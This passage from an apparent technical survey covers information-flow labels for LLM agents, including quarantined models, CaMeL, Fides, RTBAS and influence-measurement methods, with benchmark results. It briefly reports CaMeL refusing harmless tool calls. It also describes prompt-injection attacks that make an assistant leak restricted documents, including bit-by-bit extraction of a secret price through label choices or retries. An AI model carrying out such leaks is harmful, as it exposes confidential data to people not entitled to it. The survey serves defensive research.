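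They also compared Flowsh with a cruder version that labelled the output of every command untrusted and confidential. Flowsh completed 59% of the office runs and the cruder version 35%. Both joined labels in the same way, but Flowsh recorded which files each command had opened. Builders can therefore reduce over-classification by recording inputs more exactly, without changing how labels are joined.

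Some of the remaining excess comes from inputs that the model received but did not use. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to models in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs left no visible trace in the output. Most inputs to those calls did have some effect, so at least in that sense the join correctly included their labels. The model probably leaves a larger share unused when a search gives it 50 documents to answer one question.

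### What the rule misses

The join can be wrong if the labels it combines are wrong. Suppose one in ten of the company's Highly Confidential documents has lost its label and is treated as General. About 3% of 20-source summaries will then draw on Highly Confidential material but get a lower label, even if the software works correctly.

Software can at least react when a label is visibly missing. Flowsh applies a default, for example "untrusted, readable only by the user", and if it fails to record which file a command opened, it assumes the highest label. Microsoft suggests inferring the label from the tool, so that results from one that requires a login count as private. Kravchenko and colleagues instead keep the label as "unknown" while the agent works, and resolve it only when a check depends on it. If the label can't be resolved, the check fails. Waiting until then avoids blocking an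 agent over a file whose contents are never sent anywhere.

The formula also omits what the model learned in training. That is reasonable for a model trained on public text, but not for one the company has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own files, because such a model can reproduce passages from those files almost word for word. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) applies the same logic to training as to summaries, so only people who may read the whole training set can safely use the model. A model fine-tuned on the newsletter, the budget and the memo would be for Ana and Ben only, and offering it to anyone else would be declassification.

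They consider three ways around this. The company could train a separate model for each group of readers, but five employees form 31 possible groups, and every change of access means retraining. It could train one model with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to limit the effect of any one person's data. If D and D′ are training sets that differ only in one person's data, then for any set of outputs S

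```
Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ
```

When ε and δ are zero, that person's data make no difference. According to Wutschitz and colleagues, values of ε up to 10 have protected against known attacks in practice, although at 10 the bound still allows one person's data to make an output about 22,000 times as likely. The method protects people better than it protects company secrets. If Ana, Ben and Dev have all written about the Halden offer, removing any one person's files leaves the secret in the training set.

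Their preferred design leaves the model unchanged and, when someone asks a question, retrieves only documents that every intended reader may open. For a briefing to Ana, Ben and Carla, it would search the newsletter and the budget but not the memo. They tested retrieval with GPT-3, an old model, by having it predict the abstracts of journal articles. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.9 unaided, 10.6 after fine-tuning on all the articles and 9.7 when it could look up other articles by the same authors. For this task, at least, the company would lose no accuracy by keeping its files out of the training data.

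The order of searching and filtering matters in that design. Suppose a search tool ranks all the company's files, takes the best three and then removes any that Emma isn't allowed to see. If she searches for "castings" and gets two results where she usually gets three, she can guess that a restricted file mentions them. Both results carry correct labels, but their number depends on a document the model never read. Filtering before the search prevents this. Kim and colleagues similarly count listing the file names in a folder as reading, since a name or its absence can reveal information.

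Nor does the join account for compilation, since two General facts always give a General result.

### Prospects for a more exact rule

Nobody yet has a reliable way to track labels through a model more precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", its term for label creep, and proposes three research directions.

Researchers could replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. A policy would still need a limit on how much is acceptable, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether the company will make the offer. Researchers could also remove or alter an input and measure how the model's behaviour changes, which is the basis of influence-based labels. The most ambitious proposal is to study the model's internal workings until researchers can describe them as an ordinary algorithm, and then track labels through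 that algorithm.

The same paper raises the question of what to label. Nothing in the model's stream of tokens marks where the budget ends and the memo begins. Builders can use the boundaries between messages, or label web text by the site it came from. Finer labels help only if the system can keep some of the data away from the model, as Costa and colleagues' fuller planner, Fides, does by hiding data in variables. They would help the basic planner little, because it joins all the labels again as soon as the model reads the text.

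Zhang accepts the imprecision of labeling an output from everything the model read. Agent libOS keeps a source's label on the output even when the model seems not to have used that source. If someone needs to send a text that the rule would block, a person can approve that one transmission without changing the text's label.

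## Keeping restricted text out of the model's context

A context label can never be lower than the label of any text the model has read, so a builder who wants lower labels on outputs has to change what the model reads. The system can leave restricted documents out, or it can let the main model handle them without seeing their contents.

### Choosing documents to suit the audience

If the company knows in advance who will receive a text, it can fix a target label and search only the documents that fit it. Writing ⊑ for "no more restrictive than":

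```
search only documents d with   label(d) ⊑ target
then                           label(output) ⊑ target
```

The second line follows from the definition of the join, as long as the prompt and the tool descriptions also fit the target. Wutschitz and colleagues prefer a retrieval design that works this way, with the list of intended readers as the target.

The permission check has to cover the recipients as well as the person asking. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. If the search uses only Alice's permissions, Bob can hide instructions in his email that make the assistant fetch a document he isn't allowed to see. The instructions can also make it encode the document's contents in the wording of the reply, where Alice may not notice them.

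*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three places to put the filter. The search index can store permissions with each passage and check them during the search, but every policy change then requires rewriting those permissions across the index. Separate stores for separate groups give the strongest isolation, but files are duplicated and the number of stores grows with the combinations of groups. Removing forbidden passages after the search is the easiest option to build but the weakest, because only that one filter keeps restricted passages from reaching the model.

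Filtering leaves the model with less content, especially when a text has many recipients. If each recipient may open 90% of the company's files, independently of the others, three recipients have 73% of the files in common and ten have 35%. The loss is usually smaller among close colleagues, because a few permission lists often govern many of a company's documents, as Bhatt et al. observe. But a filter that works on whole files also discards harmless passages, such as the date of the board meeting in the memo.

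Keeping the memo out of the model's context also keeps out its instructions. Dev wrote in the memo that nobody should draw attention to Halden, but a model that hasn't received the memo will still report Halden's prize. Noninterference requires this, though Dev may be unhappy with the result.

In Teams group chats, Microsoft's Copilot posts an answer to the whole chat if every member is allowed to open its sources. Otherwise it first shows the answer only to the person who asked, who can approve or reject sharing it. This loses less content than filtering, but it relies on that person's judgement.

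Text that a model writes from filtered sources still needs a label. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for systems that retrieve documents, points out that preventing unauthorised retrieval does not control what happens when the user is authorised. A briefing for Ben can properly draw on the memo, but he could then forward the briefing to Emma.

### Handling a document without reading it

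Filtering doesn't help if Ben asks an agent to send the memo to Dev and then tell Carla that the newsletter is out, because the agent has to handle a document that one of the people it messages isn't allowed to read. Fides, the fuller planner that Costa and colleagues built, handles such documents with variables. Software outside the model stores the restricted text and gives the model only a name for it, such as #memo_0.

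When a tool returns a result, Fides compares the result's label with the context label. If showing the result would raise the context label, Fides hides it in a new variable. It checks structured results field by field, so the model might see who sent an email while the body stays hidden.

The model can then pass the variable to another tool by name. Just before the call, Fides replaces the name with the variable's contents, which keep their own label. The call itself has the context label. A policy can therefore require that nothing untrusted influenced the choice of recipient, while allowing untrusted text in the message.

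If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask Fides to reveal it. The contents enter the conversation, and their label joins the context label for good. With variables hidden by reader list, Ben's request goes like this:

| Step | What the main model sees | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | The request | All five |
| Read the memo | #memo_0 | All five |
| Email #memo_0 to Dev | A variable holding the confirmation | All five |
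| Email Carla about the newsletter | A confirmation | All five |
| Reveal #memo_0 | The memo | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| Email Carla again | Blocked | Ana, Ben, Dev |

The confirmation of the email to Dev goes into a variable because a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. The basic planner would have blocked even the first email to Carla.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted text and relied on checks on tool calls to protect confidentiality. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also hides confidential text, for agents that use a web browser. On a shop's page, the agent sees the price of a pair of earphones but not a customer's review, which is untrusted, or the user's saved card, which only the user and the shop may read. If the agent reveals the card number to itself, only the user and the shop may then read its context, and the review stays hidden.

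Revealing one variable at a time matters more for reader lists than for trust labels. Prudentia, a planner that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reveals all its variables once the model has revealed an untrusted one. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, this doesn't change the context's label, which is already untrusted. With reader lists it would be a mistake, because each additional variable can remove readers. Revealing the memo leaves Ana, Ben and Dev as permitted readers, and revealing the budget as well would remove Dev.

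### Asking a quarantined model

The main model cannot summarise a memo it never reads, but it can send the variable holding the memo, along with a question, to a quarantined model, which is a separate model call that has no access to tools. Fides stores the answer in another variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. The main model can then send this summary to Dev without reading it.

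Other tasks require the main model to learn something. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent must check three emails and create a calendar event if one asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model reads only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar. Constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only tokens that fit a fixed format, ensures that the answer is yes or no rather than instructions from an attacker.

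An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| A month | 12 | 3.6 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |

Repeated yes-or-no queries can together reveal a restricted value. If the offer for Halden is a whole number of millions from 1 to 64, a model can find the exact price in six queries by checking whether it is more than 32 and then halving the remaining range each time.

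Failures can also carry information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a system that retries a task after its security policy blocks an attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that retries often enough can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent whose administrator sets a budget of β bits for constrained answers and another of σ bits for signals of success or failure. For each answer, the software deducts bits based on the full range of possible answers, whichever one is given, and it also deducts bits for details such as the length of a list. With the user's input and the models' random choices held fixed, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action. This guarantee covers integrity. The paper suggests a similar budget for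 confidential disclosures, with a separate allowance for each recipient, as future work.

A confidentiality budget would be hard to set because important secrets can be very short. If the company has 200 suppliers, naming the target takes 7.6 bits, the price takes 6 and the month takes 3.6, so the main facts of the acquisition memo fit into about 17 bits. In *Trident*'s tests on tasks where the agent had to act on what it read, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of answers. Most of those bits presumably described harmless things, but a budget of that size would be large enough to leak the memo's main facts.

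Counting bits hardly helps with free text. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens, a 150-token summary can carry up to about 2,500 bits. A sensible summary uses only a fraction of this, but the format doesn't keep it below 17 bits. *Trident* therefore doesn't count bits for free text and never shows it to the main model. Constrained answers help with sorting and routing restricted documents but are nearly useless for reporting their contents.

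Researchers also disagree about what label a short answer should have. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a given run can tell a harmless exception from a real leak. In Zverev and colleagues' system, revealing even one word from an untrusted page makes the context untrusted. They compared it with UCM, a browser defence that passes constrained answers to the main model without tracking them further. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM, and none succeeded against their system.

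For confidentiality, the stricter treatment is the better default. Giving a one-bit answer about the memo a lower label than the memo itself is declassification, and someone should authorise this first.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more completely. The main model writes a program from the user's request before the system fetches any data. An interpreter then runs the program, and the main model never sees the values that the program handles. When a step requires understanding text, the program calls a quarantined model.

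Each value has what CaMeL calls capabilities, which, as *SPA* explains, record where the value came from and who may receive it. A simplified program for Ben might be:

```
memo    := read("acquisition memo")         readers: Ana, Ben, Dev
summary := quarantined("Summarise", memo)   readers: Ana, Ben, Dev
send(Dev, summary)                          allowed
send(Carla, "The newsletter is out.")       allowed
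send(Carla, summary)                        refused
```

No context label has to rise, because one value's label does not affect the labels of unrelated values. Capabilities also allow finer rules than a lattice does, such as a rule that a bank account number must come from a particular source. However, according to *SPA*, the guarantee depends on the policy for every tool being correct and complete.

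CaMeL's tracking also has a gap found in older run-time trackers. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so a branch not taken can still reveal a secret, such as whether an account balance is high.

### Which tasks these designs suit

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the agent's steps depend on the data. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the documents contained. Some data-independent tasks still need a model to read something, as a summary does. They sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack work, in this way. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

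| Kind of task | Example from the company | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | Send the memo to Dev | 26 |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Send Dev a summary of the memo | 51 |
| Data-dependent | Do whatever the memo asks | 20 |

Variables are enough for the first kind of task, and a quarantined model makes the second kind possible without raising the context label. In a data-dependent task, the main model must learn something from the document before choosing its next step. Fides can reveal a variable to the main model, but this may block later steps. CaMeL's program can branch on a value, but it cannot include steps the main model did not foresee.

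Costa and colleagues published their tests of Fides in May 2025. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against Fides. With checks on, none succeeded against either. GPT-4o completed these shares of the tasks with the checks on and no attack under way:

| Setting | Basic planner | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 73% | 41% |
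| Banking | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 20% | 48% |

Travel is the exception because the policy already let the basic planner use most of the tools it needed, and because GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, a reasoning model, Fides reached 68% on Travel.

Giving the main model more information about the rules also helps. Prudentia, which is built on Fides, gives the model each tool's policy and requires it to justify revealing a variable. Kolluri and colleagues report that with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50% for Fides and 36% for the basic planner with checks.

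The *Trident* paper reran both older designs in November 2026, again without attacks:

| Design on AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83% | 87% |
| CaMeL | 42% | 46% |
| Fides | 26% | 38% |
| Fides, with a user who approves every request | 51% | 85% |

At most 0.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL or against Fides without approvals. The Fides figures are well below the original ones, but the rerun used a later implementation and different models, so the difference is only weak evidence about the design itself. Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's checks reduced completion of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 from 67% to 38%.

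Both designs do badly on data-dependent tasks. *Trident* reports that CaMeL completed 7–9% of tasks and Fides 3–4% on a new benchmark where part of the plan depends on the content in 43 of 45 tasks. CaMeL's most common failure with GPT-4.1 was refusing a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. *Trident*'s own agent completed 54–74% of these tasks even under attack, by revealing constrained answers and asking the user for approval about once per run.

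The most recent models do better, at least when a person is available to approve requests. Zverev and colleagues tested five of them in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 56 browser tasks. Their agent completed 67–86% of the tasks, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. No attack succeeded, even though the test let the attacker choose the output of any model that had read untrusted text. But the test assumed that the user never approves an unsafe request.

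All of these benchmarks were built mainly to study attacks. None measured how often a summary reached more of the people allowed to read it than it would have under the basic planner, which is what a company with a labelling problem most needs to know.

### Does summarising force the label up?

The main objection to hiding text is that some model has to read the memo to summarise it, and whatever that model writes must take the memo's label. The objection is correct about the summary. If a quarantined model reads all three documents and writes the Friday briefing, only Ana and Ben may read the briefing, as with the basic planner.

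It does not follow that everything else must take that label. The main model can still write to Carla after arranging the summary, because the restricted text never entered its context. The agent can also ask for the briefing in parts, with a fresh quarantined call for each source:

```
part 1 := summarise(newsletter)   all five
part 2 := summarise(budget)       Ana, Ben, Carla
part 3 := summarise(memo)         Ana, Ben, Dev

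Ana, Ben:  parts 1, 2 and 3
Carla:     parts 1 and 2
Dev:       parts 1 and 3
Emma:      part 1
```

Each reader now gets everything they are entitled to see, and no text is labeled higher than its source. The method also prevents the implicit flow through omissions. The call that writes part 1 does not have the memo in its context, so the memo cannot affect whether part 1 mentions Halden's prize.

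The briefing will probably be less well written, because its parts may repeat one another and the main model cannot edit text it is not allowed to read. The main model also cannot detect a bad summary. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the main model would pass on without reading.

More seriously, no part can contain a conclusion drawn from two sources with different readers. To tell Ana whether the overspend leaves enough money for the Halden offer, a model has to read the budget and the memo together, and only she and Ben may see its answer.

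## Estimating which inputs shaped the output

Suppose the model has read the newsletter, the budget and the memo, and has written a Friday briefing that mentions only the new warehouse. If the briefing's label joins the labels of everything the model read, only Ana and Ben may read it, although every sentence could have come from the newsletter. Several research groups have tried to estimate which inputs shaped a text, so that software can drop the labels of the rest. A wrong estimate could put part of the memo under a General label, so a usable method has to make such errors harmless or limit how often they happen.

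### Searching for a lower label

Siddiqui and colleagues test whether the model could have written much the same text without the restricted documents. Let C be the documents the model read, L the join of their labels, and y the text it wrote. For any lower label L′, the software keeps only the documents that fit:

```
C[L′] = the documents in C with labels at or below L′
```

It then compares how predictable y is from each set of documents. The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the tokens of the text:

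```
perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)
```

L′ is "λ-similar" to L if removing the other documents raises the perplexity of y by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

```
perplexity(y given C[L′]) − perplexity(y given C) ≤ λ
```

Suppose the warehouse briefing has a perplexity of 2.0 given all three documents and 2.1 given only the newsletter. With a tolerance of 0.2, the label General passes. A one-line briefing about the 4% overspend would be much harder to predict from the newsletter alone, so its perplexity might rise from 2 to 3, and General would fail.

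The search starts at L and tests the labels immediately below it. It continues below each label that passes and skips everything below each label that fails. The search can return several labels when they are reader lists, though it returns only one when they are levels in a single ranking. For example, if the budget and the memo both mentioned the date of the audit, a text about the audit could go either to Ana, Ben and Carla or to Ana, Ben and Dev, and the application would have to choose.

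The search is certain to find all the lowest labels only if adding documents never makes the text less predictable. Irrelevant documents sometimes worsen a model's predictions, so the search can miss a lower label that would have worked.

### Why the model has to write the text again

After choosing L′, the software runs the model again on only the documents in C[L′]. It returns the new text with the label L′ and discards the original. The new text can't contain anything from the memo, because the memo wasn't in the second run's input. This is true even if the search picked the wrong label or a prompt injection misled it.

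The original has no such guarantee, because the model wrote it with the memo in its context. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so removing the memo may barely change the perplexity of a long text that contains a short secret. Suppose one of a briefing's 150 tokens names the acquisition target, and without the memo the probability of that token falls from 90% to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 2 rises only to about 2.09. With a tolerance of 0.2, which Siddiqui and colleagues used in one of their tests, the method would label the briefing General with the name still in it.

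Omissions are even harder to detect. If the model left out Halden's prize because the memo asked it to, the text is still fairly predictable from the newsletter, since summaries leave out many things. The label "General" would therefore probably pass. Writing the text again prevents this leak too.

A wrong label therefore makes the text worse but doesn't expose secret information. If the search wrongly rules out the budget as an influence, the new briefing will omit the overspend or, worse, contain an invented figure.

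If the company knows from the start that Emma will receive the briefing, it can skip the search and retrieve only General documents. The search is meant for texts whose readers aren't yet known, such as an answer the system stores for reuse or an email people may forward. It also accounts for information that has since become public. Once the newsletter announces the acquisition, a text that reports only the announcement can get the General label even though the model also read the memo.

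### Results on Llama-2

Siddiqui and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2025, but they ran their tests on Llama-2, a family of models from 2023. They built three data sets:

- Artificial records of people's birth dates and social security numbers, spread over 128 documents. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) possible combinations.
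- 240 pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted, with 3,465 questions. For 647 of these, the trusted article was enough and the label could improve.
- 40 conversations with an agent that searched the web, emails or a calendar. The label could improve in 20.

They compared the search with introspection, which means asking the model itself which documents influenced the answer.

| Result | 7B model | 70B model |
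|---|---|---|
| Records: search found exactly the right labels | 86% | 86% |
| Records: introspection did | 2% | 13% |
| News: search improved the label where possible | 57% | 39% |
| News: improved labels that left out a needed source | 23% | 19% |
| Agent: search improved the label where possible | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Agent: introspection did | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The news results are weaker than they look. With the 7B model, the search found the exact label for 75% of the questions, but joining both labels every time would have found it for 81%, because that many answers needed the untrusted article. In some of those cases the search chose a label that was too low, and its mistakes altered the answers.

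In the agent test, when the lower label was right, the rewritten answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as the originals did. When the untrusted source was necessary, overlap fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company could use a drop like this as a warning, for example by showing Ben both drafts when they differ a lot.

The tests are a poor guide to confidential summaries for two reasons. In the tests on records and news, the search scored correct answers from the data set rather than the model's own answers, which makes the search easier. The news and agent tests also used integrity labels. The same algorithm handles confidentiality labels, but the choice of a confidentiality label can itself disclose information.

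### What the choice of label reveals

The guarantee covers the new text but not the choice of L′, which depends on the restricted documents. The following is an inference from the algorithm, not a published result.

Suppose there are two levels and Emma receives the briefing only when it is labeled General. If it didn't arrive, she could infer that restricted material had influenced it. She would learn at most one bit per briefing this way. If she could see which of the company's 32 possible reader lists (counting the empty one) the software chose, the limit would be five bits.

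Leaking one bit a week hardly matters if nobody controls what it reveals, but an attacker might be able to control it. The attacker could send an email telling the model to quote the memo if the offer is above $32 million and to ignore it otherwise. Whether the briefing is labeled General would then show which is true. Six yes-or-no questions like this are enough to find the exact price, so the attacker would need only five more emails.

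The leak disappears if the choice of label doesn't depend on restricted text. One way to ensure this is secure multi-execution, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues describe as related to theirs. It runs a program once for each level and gives each run only the data at or below that level. Emma would receive a General briefing every Friday, whatever was in the memo. The company would pay for several briefings a week, some of which would contain very little.

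### Screening the inputs before the model writes

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply the same idea to agents but choose the label before the model writes anything. Their system repeats these steps whenever the agent is about to act or answer:

1. Software divides the conversation so far into regions, each with a label.
2. A screener marks the regions that the next step needs.
3. The software joins the labels of the marked regions.
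4. It blanks out every region whose label isn't at or below that join.
5. The model writes its answer or tool call from what remains. If a tool call breaks the policy for its label, the user has to approve it.

If Ben asks the agent to tell Carla about the warehouse, the screener should mark only his request and the newsletter. The software then hides the memo and the budget, and the email can go out. If the screener wrongly marks the memo, Ben gets an unnecessary request for approval. If it fails to mark a document that the task needs, the model may have to work without it. As in the label search, neither mistake puts the memo's contents under a lower label. The screener's choice still depends on the hidden regions, so here too the chosen label can leak a little information about them.

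Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a model judge, which reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and lists the relevant ones. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A small open model processes the agent's draft, and the software multiplies each attention weight by a measure of how much the draft's probability depends on that weight. A small neural network, trained on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, uses the resulting scores to classify each region as relevant or not. It was correct 81% of the time on test data.

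Attention alone doesn't cleanly separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. In an early trial on tool calls by Claude, 44% of the relevant inputs and at least 74% of the irrelevant ones scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the system blocked every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, with a loss of less than 1% for the judge and 3% for the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. It did worst on the Slack tasks, many of which require acting on text from untrusted websites. It completed only 22% of them with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. These tests skipped any call that needed approval, so some of the failed tasks could have succeeded with a real user to approve the calls.

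Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about private data, in payments, flight booking and shopping. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Approach | Asked for approval unnecessarily | Failed to ask, and hid data the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| Model judge | 3 | 4 |
| Attention screener | 6 | 4 |

For labelling, it matters more how often each approach found exactly the right categories of private data behind a tool call. In this small test, the judge did so about 70% of the time and the attention screener 57%. A plain join, which assumes that every call used all the private data in the conversation, also scored 57%, but it led to more approval requests than the attention screener.

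By default, RTBAS treats a region without a label as public and trusted, so a budget figure that has lost its label could go to anyone. A builder who copies the design should change this default. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

On the banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the agent's average token use, from about 2,700 to 5,000 with attention and 5,900 with the judge. Zhong and colleagues argue that the label search is slower still, with 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. Those figures, 2⁴ and 2⁶, fit labels that combine freely, such as reader lists drawn from four to six people. For a plain ranking of four levels, the search needs at most three checks and one new draft.

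### Measuring influence in bits

The label search and RTBAS determine only whether an input matters. Quantitative information flow, an established branch of the theory, measures how much an output reveals about an input. The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. Suppose Emma thinks it equally likely that the company will or won't bid for Halden. If the word "castings" appears in 90% of briefings when a bid is coming and in 10% when it isn't, checking for the word gives her 0.53 bits of information about the bid. If the word appears equally often in both cases, she learns nothing from it.

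Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a 2026 method, measures the flow of information from a span of the prompt to a single output token. A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF defines the flow as the mutual information I(U; Y) between the next token Y and a little random noise U, with variance τ, added to the span's embeddings. This is how much information Y carries about the noise.

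Computing it exactly would require the model's output for every possible value of the noise. GIF uses derivatives to find an upper bound instead:

```
J = how the model's final internal state changes
    when each number in the span's embeddings changes slightly
W = the matrix that turns this state into a score for each token
F = diag(p) − p·pᵀ, where p lists the token probabilities

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
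I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)
```

J is the Jacobian, and Id is the identity matrix. M describes how strongly each small change in the span shifts the probabilities of the next token. The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets weaker. Computing J in full takes thousands of passes through a large model for each output token, so the software estimates the size of M from a few random probes. In a check on 150 tokens, even the crudest estimate ranked the inputs almost the same way as the exact calculation (rank correlation 0.96).

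One test case shows why measuring influence is useful for labels. An agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that included a neighbour's name but not his address. GIF found no flow from the address to the comment, whereas the attention weights in the model's last layer attributed 9% of the influence to the address.

### What the proof covers

GIF's developers proved the inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof assumes that the model's internal state responds smoothly to small changes in the span. It covers the estimate from random probes, but takes that technique's known accuracy as given. It doesn't cover later decisions that a labelling system needs, such as how much flow is acceptable.

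The guarantee is also "local", meaning that it covers only tiny changes to the existing text. The theorem gives no bound for large changes, such as replacing the memo with a blank page or a memo about another company, which are the changes that matter when asking whether the memo influenced the briefing.

Xu and colleagues show with a small example how far apart the two can be. Suppose an input u determines a model's answer as follows:

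```
score of "yes" = 20u        score of "no" = 0

u =  1:   probability of "yes" ≈ 0.999999998
          change in its logarithm per unit of u ≈ 0.00000004
u = −1:   the model answers "no"
```

At u = 1, the input decides the answer, but changing it slightly has almost no effect, so the measured flow is close to zero. This happens because the matrix F shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the next token. GIF's bound is still correct, since almost no information about the noise gets through, but a score near zero doesn't prove that the input was irrelevant. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, showed such certainty in one in five outputs, giving other tokens less than 1% of the probability on average.

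A company may want to label a short, confident answer. But if Carla's agent asks whether the company has plans for Halden and the model answers "yes" with near certainty, GIF may report almost no flow from the memo.

### Results for GIF

GIF's developers tested it on records of agents running on six open models. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, contain prompt injections. AgentDAM tests whether an agent that uses websites discloses private data unnecessarily. The developers knew which input tokens were injected or private, and measured what share of the 50 most influential tokens came from that set. A good method should give a higher share in runs where the agent broke the rules.

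The table gives averages over the six models. The ROC area is the chance that a bad run scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The precision–recall area is the average precision (the share of flagged runs that were bad) across all levels of recall (the share of bad runs that the method flags).

| Benchmark | ROC area, GIF | ROC area, RTBAS attention | Precision–recall area, GIF | Precision–recall area, RTBAS attention |
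|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

GIF's reported recall is near-perfect, but a method can achieve that by flagging nearly everything. On AgentDAM, the only test of confidentiality, its average precision was 0.44. Guessing would probably have scored a little under 0.3, since the attention method ranked runs hardly better than chance and scored 0.31. GIF is therefore informative about private data but would raise many false alarms.

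It works better as a guide for a second model. A model shown only the one to three most influential spans judged whether to allow the agent's action about as well as with the full record, and sometimes better. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing a single span used 63–73% fewer tokens. With three spans, the small Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 reading the full records on both benchmarks, at less than an eightieth of the cost. However, the decision again depends on a model's judgment.

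GIF needs a model's internal weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. A small open model can be used instead. When Qwen 3 0.6B analysed the records of GPT OSS 120B, a model 200 times its size, the F1 score changed by at most 0.7 points. But the proof then applies to the small model's computation, not to that of the model that wrote the text.

### Deciding that an input did not matter

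To drop the memo's label from an existing text, software has to establish that the memo had no influence on it, which is harder than identifying the most influential inputs. Xu and colleagues compared eight methods for this task on calls to language models in open-source programs. They had three recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read each prompt and output and identify which inputs the output reflected, and they treated the majority view as the correct answer.

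Several of the methods are forms of context attribution, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output. Leave-one-out removes one input and measures how much less likely the output becomes. ContextCite removes random combinations of inputs and fits a simple linear model to the effects. Replacement swaps an input for a plausible alternative. Xu and colleagues' Sightline records how strongly each of the model's attention heads (separate units that weigh earlier tokens) attends to an input. It then uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from these patterns whether the model used the input.

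They set each method's threshold so that it missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered. For Qwen3-8B, the methods then correctly cleared these shares of the inputs that didn't matter:

| Method | Irrelevant inputs cleared |
|---|---|
| Sightline | 66% |
| RTBAS attention | 29% |
| Replacement | 22% |
| ContextCite | 16% |
| Leave-one-out | 14% |
| GIF | 3% |

GIF beat RTBAS's attention method in tests by GIF's developers but lost to it here. These results are compatible because GIF is good at finding strong influences, but confident outputs push the scores of some important inputs close to zero. A threshold low enough to include those inputs excludes almost nothing.

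Leave-one-out has a different weakness. Suppose the budget reports the 4% overspend and an email from Ben repeats it. Removing only one of them leaves the briefing just as likely, so the method scores both as having no influence. When Xu and colleagues added two copies of an input to the prompt, leave-one-out's ROC area fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.54 and 0.69, while Sightline's stayed at 0.99 or higher. The label search avoids this mistake because it removes all the documents above a label together.

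Sightline's 1% comes from a statistical procedure called conformal prediction. The software takes one input that mattered from each of about 1,000 groups of programs and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores. If new calls resemble the old ones, an input that matters will fall below the threshold at most 1% of the time on average. At that rate, about ten in a thousand briefings that drew on the memo would lose its label, and nobody would know which ones. The average also gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose the wording of an input, although no attack got past the policy checks when Xu and colleagues tried Sightline in an agent.

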